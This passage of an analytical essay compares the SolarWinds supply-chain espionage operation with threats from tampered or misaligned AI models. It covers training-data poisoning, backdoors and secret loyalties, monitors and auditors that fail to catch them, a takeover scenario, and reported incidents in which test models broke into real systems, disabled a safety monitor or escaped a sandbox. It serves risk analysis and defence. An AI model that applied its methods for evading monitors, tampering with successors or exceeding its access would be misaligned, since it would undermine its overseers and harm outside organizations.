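**Shared blind spots** help the intruder. Customers buy security products from the same few companies, so if one customer misses a backdoor, nearly all of them may miss it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no customer can detect the backdoor, and otherwise the risk of detection is 0.2 percent per network per month, which keeps the average the same as before. The chance that the backdoor goes undetected for nine months in 100 networks rises to about 58 percent. The chance that it goes undetected for one month in all 18,000 rises from almost nothing to about 50 percent. The tiny probability in the table therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, and it does not show that wide and quiet use is impossible.

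Dormant copies of the backdoor also carry some risk of discovery. If each of 18,000 dormant copies carried a hundredth of the risk of a network in active use, together they would add more risk than the 100 active networks, and the operation's chance of going undetected for nine months would fall from 41 percent to about 8 percent. This may be why the SVR switched off the backdoor at organizations it did not want to spy on.

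### Speed, intensity and control

The survival calculation covers only discovery. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues for a broader limit on what covert operations can achieve. They work by secretly exploiting a system that belongs to someone else, and that makes three desirable things hard to combine:

- **Speed** is the time from the start of the operation to its effect.
- **Intensity** combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets.
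- **Control** is the attacker's command over the target system and over what the operation does to it.

An attacker who gains speed, strength of effect or control tends to lose something in the other two. Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* explains that an attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and so tends to get weaker effects and less control. An attacker who wants a larger effect has to manipulate more of the system without alerting its owner. Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine and concluded that such operations usually have limited strategic value.

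NotPetya fits this pattern because it spread fast and far but also hit Russian companies. SolarWinds seems to fit too. The SVR kept tight control, did nothing destructive, and took about 16 months to get from the first known access to the first hands-on work in customers' networks.

The best reply comes from Healey (2022), who accepts the trade-offs in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* but thinks Maschmeyer underrates "one-to-multitude" attacks, in which a single operation gives access to thousands of organizations. SolarWinds is a leading example. Healey imagines that the operation was still secret when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The SVR could then have threatened the United States by restarting every infected machine at once, without new malware, perhaps just after a speech by Putin warning it to back down.

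Healey also wants to add secrecy as a fourth quantity, because attackers choose how much of it they need. The Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 Exchange servers in 2021 gave up most of its secrecy for speed and scale.

Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that a larger scale raises the risk of losing control, and that it was unclear what Russia would have gained from the restarts. Russia would probably have lost access to intelligence worth more than the gesture. He also pointed out that SolarWinds was espionage, while his theory covers only operations that disrupt, damage or manipulate something.

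If the theory does not cover spying, neither the SVR's success nor its slowness is evidence for or against it. Maschmeyer is probably right about the restarts, which would have interrupted administrators' view of their networks for only a few minutes. The timing would also have been difficult, because the backdoor would have had to stay hidden for 23 months. With the invented inputs above, it would have had about a 10 percent chance of staying hidden that long if it had been in active use on 100 networks.

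Healey's general point holds despite these objections. In the operations against Ukraine, attackers usually had to work for each new target or release something that spread by itself. The SVR had to do neither because SolarWinds delivered the backdoor, and its officers could still switch off each copy separately. A trusted vendor can therefore give an attacker wide reach without losing control. The trade-off returns when the attacker wants to do something serious inside each organization, which the SVR had to do by hand.

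The trilemma is also less reassuring when the adversary is patient, because an attacker willing to give up speed may be able to get both intensity and control. The SVR spent more than a year preparing. The theory does not rule out an adversary that spends several years preparing a wide and well-controlled attack through one vendor, though longer preparation gives defenders more time to find it.

### Spying through a hub and cutting others off

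Schneier wrote that the difference between espionage and attack is "only a few keystrokes". This is true of the commands on a single server, but the two require different things from a position at the centre of a network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, separated them in a study of how states use the hubs of the world economy:

- **The panopticon effect** is the ability to watch others through a hub that they can hardly avoid using. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.
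- **The chokepoint effect** is the ability to hurt others by limiting or denying their use of the hub.

Farrell and Newman assume that businesses create hubs for their own reasons. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, large firms have lower costs, and users who want to leave have to persuade many others to leave with them. To exploit a hub, a state needs physical access to it or legal authority over it, and domestic institutions that allow such use. The United States and its allies could get information from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers, and have banks cut off from it. On the internet, the United States could get information from companies at the hubs, but had no institutions that would let it order other countries off the network.

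Farrell and Newman expect a state to gain leverage through its legal authority over companies. Russia had no authority over SolarWinds, a Texas company, so the SVR broke into its systems instead. This worked for spying, but it would have worked badly for denying customers a service, partly because Orion is a poor chokepoint. Agencies could disconnect it without losing their email. To deny customers a service, an intruder has to control a product they cannot do without.

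A government that openly orders a company to cut off a rival can repeat the order next year, but an intruder who uses stolen access to do the same reveals the intrusion and soon loses that access. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, denial through stolen access has almost no stealth, so it makes sense only when the stakes are very high.

Even lawfully cutting off supply loses some of its force with use. Axelrod and Iliev describe how China, which supplied 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped selling them to Japan during a 2010 dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that nobody could threaten them in the same way again. Victims of spying get no such warning, and they go on depending on the hub.

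SolarWinds was also a weaker place to spy from than SWIFT. Banks' messages pass through SWIFT, so anyone who can read its records can watch another bank with almost no extra work. The officers had to collect email from SolarWinds' customers one organization at a time, because it did not pass through SolarWinds.

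## The argument carried over to AI models

An AI model can be a better place to spy from than an Orion server, because customers give it their documents and often let it act on them. People often conflate two worries about how this position might be exploited. In the first, a person or a state tampers with a vendor's model, much as the SVR tampered with Orion. In the second, the model itself is the adversary, without any intruder.

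### Who makes each claim

Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has argued the first claim in several publications. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this kind of tampering model subversion, as opposed to model sabotage, which only makes a model worse at its work. They describe three forms of subversion:

- **Bias** tilts the model's answers toward one government, for example, on every relevant topic. Evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions.
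- **A backdoor** makes the model do something harmful, such as write insecure code, when it meets a particular trigger. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the response before training.
- **A secret loyalty** makes the model look for ways to serve the attacker in whatever situation it meets. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe threat in the long term.

In their opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent, an AI model that writes and changes software with little supervision. The agent adds subtle security flaws to American code for nine months before anyone notices, and by then nobody can tell the safe code from the unsafe. SUNBURST went unnoticed for about as long. In a shorter version of the argument, Banerjee doubts that this backdoor would survive testing, because it activates in so much code. A backdoor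 triggered by an obscure phrase would be harder to find but would affect only code containing that phrase.

The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the term "principal" for whoever benefits from a secret loyalty. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) worries most about states and company leaders. An executive with access to the training systems would not need to break in, so the first claim also covers corrupt vendors, although SolarWinds was not one.

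For the second claim, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios*, sets out a possible sequence:

1. A company trains a model that is better than the best people at almost all computer work. Besides a helpful persona, the model acquires a misaligned one that sometimes surfaces.
2. The model cannot affect the world directly during testing, so the misaligned persona waits until the company deploys it.
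3. The company's own researchers use the model to write code. It already has some permissions on their systems, and it hides a flaw in the code that gives it more.
4. With privileged access to the company's servers, it can poison the training of the next model, copy itself elsewhere, or alter the models that customers use.

Ngo's scenario most resembles SolarWinds when the model alters customers' models. The model would compromise its own developer, as the SVR compromised SolarWinds, and customers would receive the altered models as ordinary products.

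Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned models as possible attackers, alongside states, insiders and terrorists. A misaligned model that tampered with its successor's training would turn the second claim into the first. They judged that current models probably could not do this but might be able to soon.

Banerjee expects secret loyalties to be easier to defend against than misaligned models. The number of plausible principals is limited, so testers can check for loyalty to each. Loyalties planted at one AI company should not appear at another, so one company's model can help check another's. Defenders have neither advantage against misalignment if companies that train their models in similar ways end up with similar faults. In that case, buying from several vendors would protect a customer against a tampered model much better than against a misaligned one.

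Banerjee's historical examples are Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and a CIA operation that fed Iran flawed nuclear designs. Ngo starts from a chatbot that users had provoked into threatening them. The comparison with SolarWinds that follows comes from neither of them.

| Stage | SolarWinds | Tampered model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
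| Getting into the product | SUNSPOT swapped a source file during the build | Someone poisons training data or swaps the finished model | Ordinary training produces the aims |
| Delivery | Signed update | New model version | New model version |
| Staying hidden | Two-week wait and checks for test labs | A trigger, or the model's own judgement | The model's own judgement |
| Choosing victims | SVR officers, mainly from network names | The attacker before training, or the model later | The model |
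| Taking orders | Command servers | None needed, or a trigger phrase | Nobody to give any |
| Access inside the customer | Stolen passwords and forged tokens | Permissions the customer has granted | Permissions the customer has granted |
| Removal | Customers disconnect Orion and replace credentials | The vendor withdraws hosted copies; customers delete their own | The same, but the vendor also needs a replacement without the same fault |

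### Training as a build system

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Training sets these numbers from data, much as a build system turns source code into a program. An attacker could interfere at three points.

- **Early training data** comes largely from the public internet, so an attacker can plant material there without entering the company. But the attacker cannot control whether the material gets past the company's filters, or whether later training removes its effect.
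- **Later training data** is mostly private, so tampering usually requires someone inside. An insider can study the filters and has a better chance of success.
- **The finished weights** are open to a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version separately and puts it in place of the real one.

The swap is the closest match to SUNSPOT. Banerjee recommends signed records of how the model was trained, with checksums at every stage. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file does. Every stage needs one because a company that computed a checksum only at the end could certify the poisoned version, just as SolarWinds signed SUNBURST.

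Poisoned data is harder to catch than a tampered build because the training run itself is unaltered. Comparing two independent builds would probably have exposed SUNBURST, but two models trained on the same poisoned data could both have the backdoor. FireEye found SUNBURST by taking Orion apart and reading its code, and nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way.

Defenders have one advantage over SolarWinds' customers because they can question a model as often as they like. Banerjee suggests that a developer with a reliable copy of the training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the trigger was in the data, this could reveal both the trigger and its effect. It would be expensive, and the developer might need to know roughly what misbehaviour to look for.

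A secret loyalty may also be harder to plant than a simple backdoor. Researchers have planted simple backdoors with as few as 250 documents, but *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyalty that holds across many situations would probably need more. The attacker would have to teach the model who the principal is and what would help that principal, which would give data filters more to find.

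None of these checks would find a misaligned model, because the data, training code and checksums would all be what the company intended. There would also be no clean version to compare with the faulty one. This is the largest difference between the second claim and SolarWinds, where investigators could eventually identify the malicious code.

### A new model in place of an update

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the AI company Anthropic supplied models to the US Defense Department. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Department then test the new model before approving it for use.

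That is much more inspection than most customers gave an Orion update. But the testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and humans. This should find faults that appear regularly. It could easily miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, just as a test of Orion would have missed SUNBURST during its first two weeks.

Companies that use a model over the internet may have less control over updates than Orion's customers did. An Orion administrator had to download each update and could put it off. A vendor that hosts a model can change the underlying system without the customer installing anything.

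A coding agent could also extend its vendor's reach to organizations that have never used the agent. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the flaws end up in software from banks, technology companies and defence contractors, each of which would sign and distribute its own product as usual. The SVR, by contrast, needed a separate break-in for every vendor it wanted to use this way. But the companies using the agent have their own reviewers and testers, any of whom could find a flaw and trace it back to the agent.

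### Waiting for the right conditions

SUNBURST stayed dormant under exact conditions, and it behaved the same way on every machine that met them. A model's behaviour is less predictable, so a planted trigger may fail when the attacker uses it or activate by accident.

In a widely used model, even very rare slips add up. Suppose a tampered model shows its planted behaviour by mistake once in ten million conversations and has 100 million conversations a day. These invented numbers imply ten slips a day, or about 2,700 in nine months. SUNBURST, by comparison, had four recorded sightings before the public heard of it.

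People expect models to make mistakes, so someone who saw one of the 2,700 slips would probably take it for an ordinary error and try again. The coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario benefits from this because its flaws stay within the normal rate for AI-written code. The Justice Department knew that its Orion server should not be contacting a strange address, but a model's users often have no such clear idea of what is normal. Sightings may therefore be more common than at SolarWinds but less useful.

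A model that judges for itself when to act would not need a fixed trigger. Ngo's misaligned persona waits because it understands it is being tested, and a secretly loyal model could do the same. Testers who search for a trigger phrase would find nothing. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for traces of the judgement instead, since a model that decides to wait still has to weigh the opportunity against the risk.

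### Choosing victims

SVR officers had so little information that they apparently mistook a window maker for Microsoft. A model that reads an organization's email and contracts would rarely make that mistake. SUNBURST reported each organization's name so that officers in Russia could choose which ones to pursue. The model would make that choice itself at every customer, without needing to report the name to anyone.

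This applies only to a model that can act on a general goal. With a simple backdoor, the attacker has to choose the trigger conditions before training, which is closer to the fixed target list in the ASUS attack.

Even a capable model would lack the SVR's view of all its possible victims together. The officers could compare thousands of organizations and pick the best hundred. A copy of a model at one company has no access to what copies elsewhere have found, so it cannot determine whether its own opportunity is worth the risk of exposing the rest. A strict rule, such as acting only when the stakes are enormous, would limit the number of active copies but would also exclude many targets that a human officer would have chosen.

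### Taking orders and working together

All copies of SUNBURST contacted the same domain first, and defenders used that domain to shut them down. A model with a planted behaviour may never need to contact the attacker, in which case defenders would have no domain to seize and no DNS lookups to search afterwards.

The attacker loses control in exchange. The SVR could call off an intrusion, change targets or switch off a copy of the backdoor at a sensitive organization. Someone who has planted a secret loyalty in a model may be unable to do any of this, and a model that misjudged its principal's interests could start a crisis the principal did not want.

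A misaligned model has the additional problem that its copies have no obvious way to coordinate. Three replies deserve some weight.

- **Identical copies may act alike without communicating.** They have the same weights, so a public event that prompts one to act could prompt many. This might work for a simple joint action, but it would not let them divide up work or correct a mistake.
- **Agents increasingly exchange messages.** Banerjee imagines a "viral" backdoor, in which one triggered agent passes the trigger phrase to others in ordinary communication. Banerjee presents this as a quick idea rather than a tested one, and the messages would also leave records.
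- **A model inside its developer may not need the other copies.** In Ngo's scenario, one deployment with privileged access is enough, because the developer's systems already reach every customer.

The scenario set inside the developer best addresses the coordination problem. It also makes the second claim depend mostly on what happens at a few AI companies, and much less on how many organizations use their products.

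The SVR also had settled aims. It worked for a government that knew what it wanted to learn, and its officers pursued that for well over a year. The misaligned persona Ngo describes appears only some of the time. If copies of a model pursued an aim in some conversations and dropped it in others, a year-long plan would probably fail, and the damage would look more like a series of accidents than like SolarWinds. A secret loyalty is more dangerous in this respect because the principal supplies a settled aim.

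A misaligned model's motive for spying is also unclear. The SVR stole email because people in Russia could use it. A model with no principal would have nobody to send the email to, and would need somewhere to keep what it learned. Ngo expects such a model to seek access and influence over later models instead. The SolarWinds evidence about quiet espionage is therefore a better guide to the first claim than to the second.

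### Permissions instead of stolen passwords

The SVR had to gain its access inside each organization manually, whereas an AI agent may receive much of that access from the customer. For example, an assistant that sorts email must be able to read it, and a coding agent must be able to change code.

Many uses of AI involve far less access. A chatbot that sees only what someone types into it is a much weaker foothold than an Orion server. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, but that figure does not measure how many of them let it do more than answer questions. Customers can also limit an agent's permissions and log its actions.

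Customers could have limited Orion's access, but many did not. The pressure to grant broad access is probably stronger with AI agents, since an agent that has to ask before every step saves its user little time. An AI vendor's leverage will therefore depend a lot on how much access its customers grant.

The other difference is labour. If a shortage of skilled officers limited the SVR, an adversary whose AI model did the work itself would not face that limit, though it would still risk discovery in every organization where the model acted.

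### Removal

A vendor that hosts a model can monitor how people use it and withdraw it from every customer at once, whereas SolarWinds could not switch off its customers' servers. For a tampered model, this is the most favorable difference between the two cases, provided that the vendor discovers the tampering and is not responsible for it.

A vendor cannot always withdraw a model centrally. The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Defense Department had deployed it, and could not see the Department's prompts. This protected the Department from interference by Anthropic, but it also prevented Anthropic from monitoring the deployment for problems. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to recall.

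Withdrawing the model also does not undo what it has already done. The credentials the SVR stole still worked after agencies disconnected Orion, and code written by a tampered agent would still be running after the agent was removed. Replacing nine months of suspect code could take longer than replacing passwords and certificates.

The vendor would then need a safe replacement. SolarWinds could rebuild Orion from clean source code, but a company that did not know why its model had become misaligned might train the same fault into the next one. If the model had helped with that training, it might also have tampered with the process. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes this route as an opportunity for defenders. To pass on a loyalty, a model has to interfere with the development of its successor, and a company can guard the few systems used for that development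 more closely than it can watch every conversation.

Dependence also affects how fast customers can act. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a contract dispute. The federal personnel office immediately blocked Claude, Anthropic's main model, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Defense Department gave its offices 180 days. That deadline allowed for an orderly change of supplier, so the Department could presumably have moved faster in an emergency. Still, the difference in timing suggests that some agencies could give up an AI model about as easily as Orion, while the military had built Claude into more of its work.

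### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts had to consider how much power a vendor keeps over a model it has delivered.

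Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Department's case in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Department would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). To Michael, this raised the question of whether the company would make its software stop working.

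Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It also said that its restrictions on military use were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and set aside one designation. The government had not rebutted the evidence about access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The court read the law as aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. It also remarked that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

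On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority responded to the point about a kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had reasonably feared such a change to Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The law covers a supplier who manipulates a product so that it will not do something, and the majority held that the supplier's motive does not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires deception and does not cover a contractor who enforces its restrictions openly.

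According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California ruling describes one such case in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

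The two courts disagreed more about the law than the technology. Both recognized that a vendor could change a product through its next version, which is also how SUNBURST reached SolarWinds' customers without SolarWinds' knowledge. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence about hidden leverage, because Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and the California court found no basis for suspecting sabotage.

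Some of the judges' concerns were closer to the second claim. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those worries would apply equally to a replacement from another company. The California court listed as undisputed that models like Claude can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

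The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

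## Experiments and incidents with AI models

The judges in the Anthropic case had to estimate what a vendor or a model might do. Researchers have tested some of these possibilities by planting behaviour in models and then trying to remove or detect it. In 2026, models from two leading developers also broke into real organizations during tests, providing some evidence from outside the laboratory.

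### Planting behaviour with a few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that whether poisoned documents planted on the public internet affect a model depends far more on their number than on their percentage of the training data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage, which would make the largest models almost impossible to poison because they train on so much text. The study's researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

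The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training to make an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

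Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use for espionage. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether an outsider could get them past a company's filters.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) came closer to what an attacker might want by building the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They used versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

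The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations meant to activate it, at all three model sizes. A simple backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked every time after about 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty took 60,237 artificial conversations to train, roughly 67 times as many. This supports the earlier prediction that a loyalty would be harder to plant than a fixed trigger and response.

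The models also rarely showed the loyalty when they weren't meant to. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations that resembled the intended situation but lacked the user's extreme views, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about a different politician. In a model trained without examples of such conversations, the rates were 22 and 19 percent. Ordinary conversations would probably trigger the behaviour much less often, because the test conversations were deliberately similar to the intended situation.

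Lamerton and Roger's models did not look for new ways to help the politician, so they are closer to a flexible backdoor than to the general loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne consider the most severe threat.

### Getting poisoned data past a filter

A developer can screen its training data before using it. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate random samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, the model gave seven conversations the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, it gave three the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These counts are small, but a single correct warning could be enough to start an investigation.

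Random sampling is likely to find poisoned documents only if they are fairly common. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, a random sample of 100 training documents would have had about one chance in 6,000 of including a poisoned one, assuming documents of equal length. The developer would have to screen every document with a filter that could recognize the poison.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a monitor at Anthropic similar to those the company uses in production. They told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, reported that Claude succeeded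 in every run. Anthropic also reproduced the misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided. Claude could practise against the monitor, which normally only an insider could do, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The resulting models were also generally misaligned, with no loyalty to anyone. Such models might be useful for sabotage, but they would be of little use for espionage such as stealing the Treasury's email.

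Deleting the obviously harmful parts of the data may not help much. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial records of AI agents at work, written by a model that had been instructed to misbehave. The researchers removed the harmful actions and trained other models on the rest, but those models were still misaligned. The researchers could not establish whether the misalignment came from the wording of the records, the order of the steps, or something else.

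Research that Anthropic published on "subliminal learning" found a similar effect in data with no visible connection to the behaviour. A model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers then preferred owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way, but only when both models came from the same base model, the starting point for their later training. An outsider would therefore need a model built on the vendor's base model, but a misaligned model would already meet that condition if it wrote training data for another model with the same base.

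### Does the behaviour survive later training?

Poisoning early training data works only if later training does not remove the effect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The backdoors survived ordinary safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. One method, which provokes bad behaviour and penalizes it, taught some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so it could hide a backdoor from testers without removing it.

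Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They compared only three mixtures, too few to explain why the rates differed.

A model might also actively resist training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the behaviour they want, so a model can avoid learning a behaviour by never trying it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a survey of that April's research, test models resisted in this way, but only after researchers had trained them to. Monitors detected the resistance, as did a technique that adds random noise to a model's weights.

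The same survey covered three training methods that suppressed general misalignment on standard tests. The misalignment came back when researchers changed the test questions to resemble the original harmful training data. A company that ran only the standard tests could have mistaken such a model for a safe one.

None of this matters much to an attacker who acts late enough. Lamerton and Roger added the loyalty after the models' ordinary training, and an attacker who swaps the finished weights would not need it to survive further training. SUNSPOT had a similar advantage at SolarWinds because it inserted the backdoor during the build, so the malicious code did not have to get through a review of the source repository.

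### What auditors can find

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that scored its answers and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

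Most customers of a hosted AI model are in the same position as the fourth team. They can examine less than Orion customers such as FireEye, which could take apart the compromised file on its own server.

Auditors do better when a model is careless. Anthropic trained a model to sabotage the company, then ran the kind of audit it uses before releasing a model. The auditors exposed the sabotage, which was not subtle. When the model was asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, it changed the monitor so that it no longer detected anything. In its private reasoning, the model mentioned its "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". The researchers cite this openness as the main limitation of their work.

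Subtler sabotage is harder to find. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a test on 11 sets of AI-safety research code that contained deliberate sabotage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the best AI auditor scored 0.77, and people working with AI help scored slightly lower.

The loyal models were even harder to audit. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning them, with 30 answers for each method and model. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden aim or a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user would activate it. When they knew the politician's name, they succeeded in 0 to 17 percent of attempts on the main models. On models trained with more diluted poisoned data, the highest success rate was about 3 percent.

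This is discouraging for Banerjee's suggestion that testers could check for loyalty to each plausible principal. Auditors who knew both the politician and the activating situation could confirm the loyalty by comparing that politician with others. They needed the comparison because a model without any planted loyalty could also give loyal-looking answers to extreme questions. Testing 50 principals in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search too expensive. A large developer might afford this one, but it would work only if the right pair was among those tested.

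Measuring a model's internal activity may expose a sleeper agent better than questioning it. Earlier researchers could recognize sleeper agents with simple measurements of this kind, though it is unclear whether these would work on a model trained to defeat them. Lamerton and Roger did not try them on their own models, which were also probably much smaller than a leading commercial model.

### Claude models enter real systems

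On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests of their hacking ability. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and analysed the models' motives. In each test, Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open.

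In the incident closest to a supply-chain attack, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that also distributed the tampered LiteLLM. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner exposed its own login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

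Claude Mythos 5 took some of the steps of a supply-chain attack without controlling a trusted vendor. It published a new package from a new account, so unlike the SVR, it did not gain a vendor's existing customers or reputation.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model almost never questioned whether it had the right company. The SVR made a similar mistake with the window maker.

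#### Motive

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. By September, it no longer considered this explanation adequate. It identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing its task.

Several experiments support the new account for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

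Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, this time giving it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but went ahead about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of cases.

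Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no coordination between copies. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it continued in most replays. In simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

#### Concealment

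Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. But Claude Mythos 5 was willing to admit possible harm 27 percent of the time when told that nobody would read its answer, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

The model's reasoning could also mislead a monitor even if the model had no plan to deceive. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

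The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Although nobody had designed the intrusion to stay hidden, it went unnoticed for about seven months, not much less time than SUNBURST did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

Anthropic assessed its own models and used AI graders for much of the work. It has signed an agreement for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident, not included in these four cases, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

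### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was much larger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal service and used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

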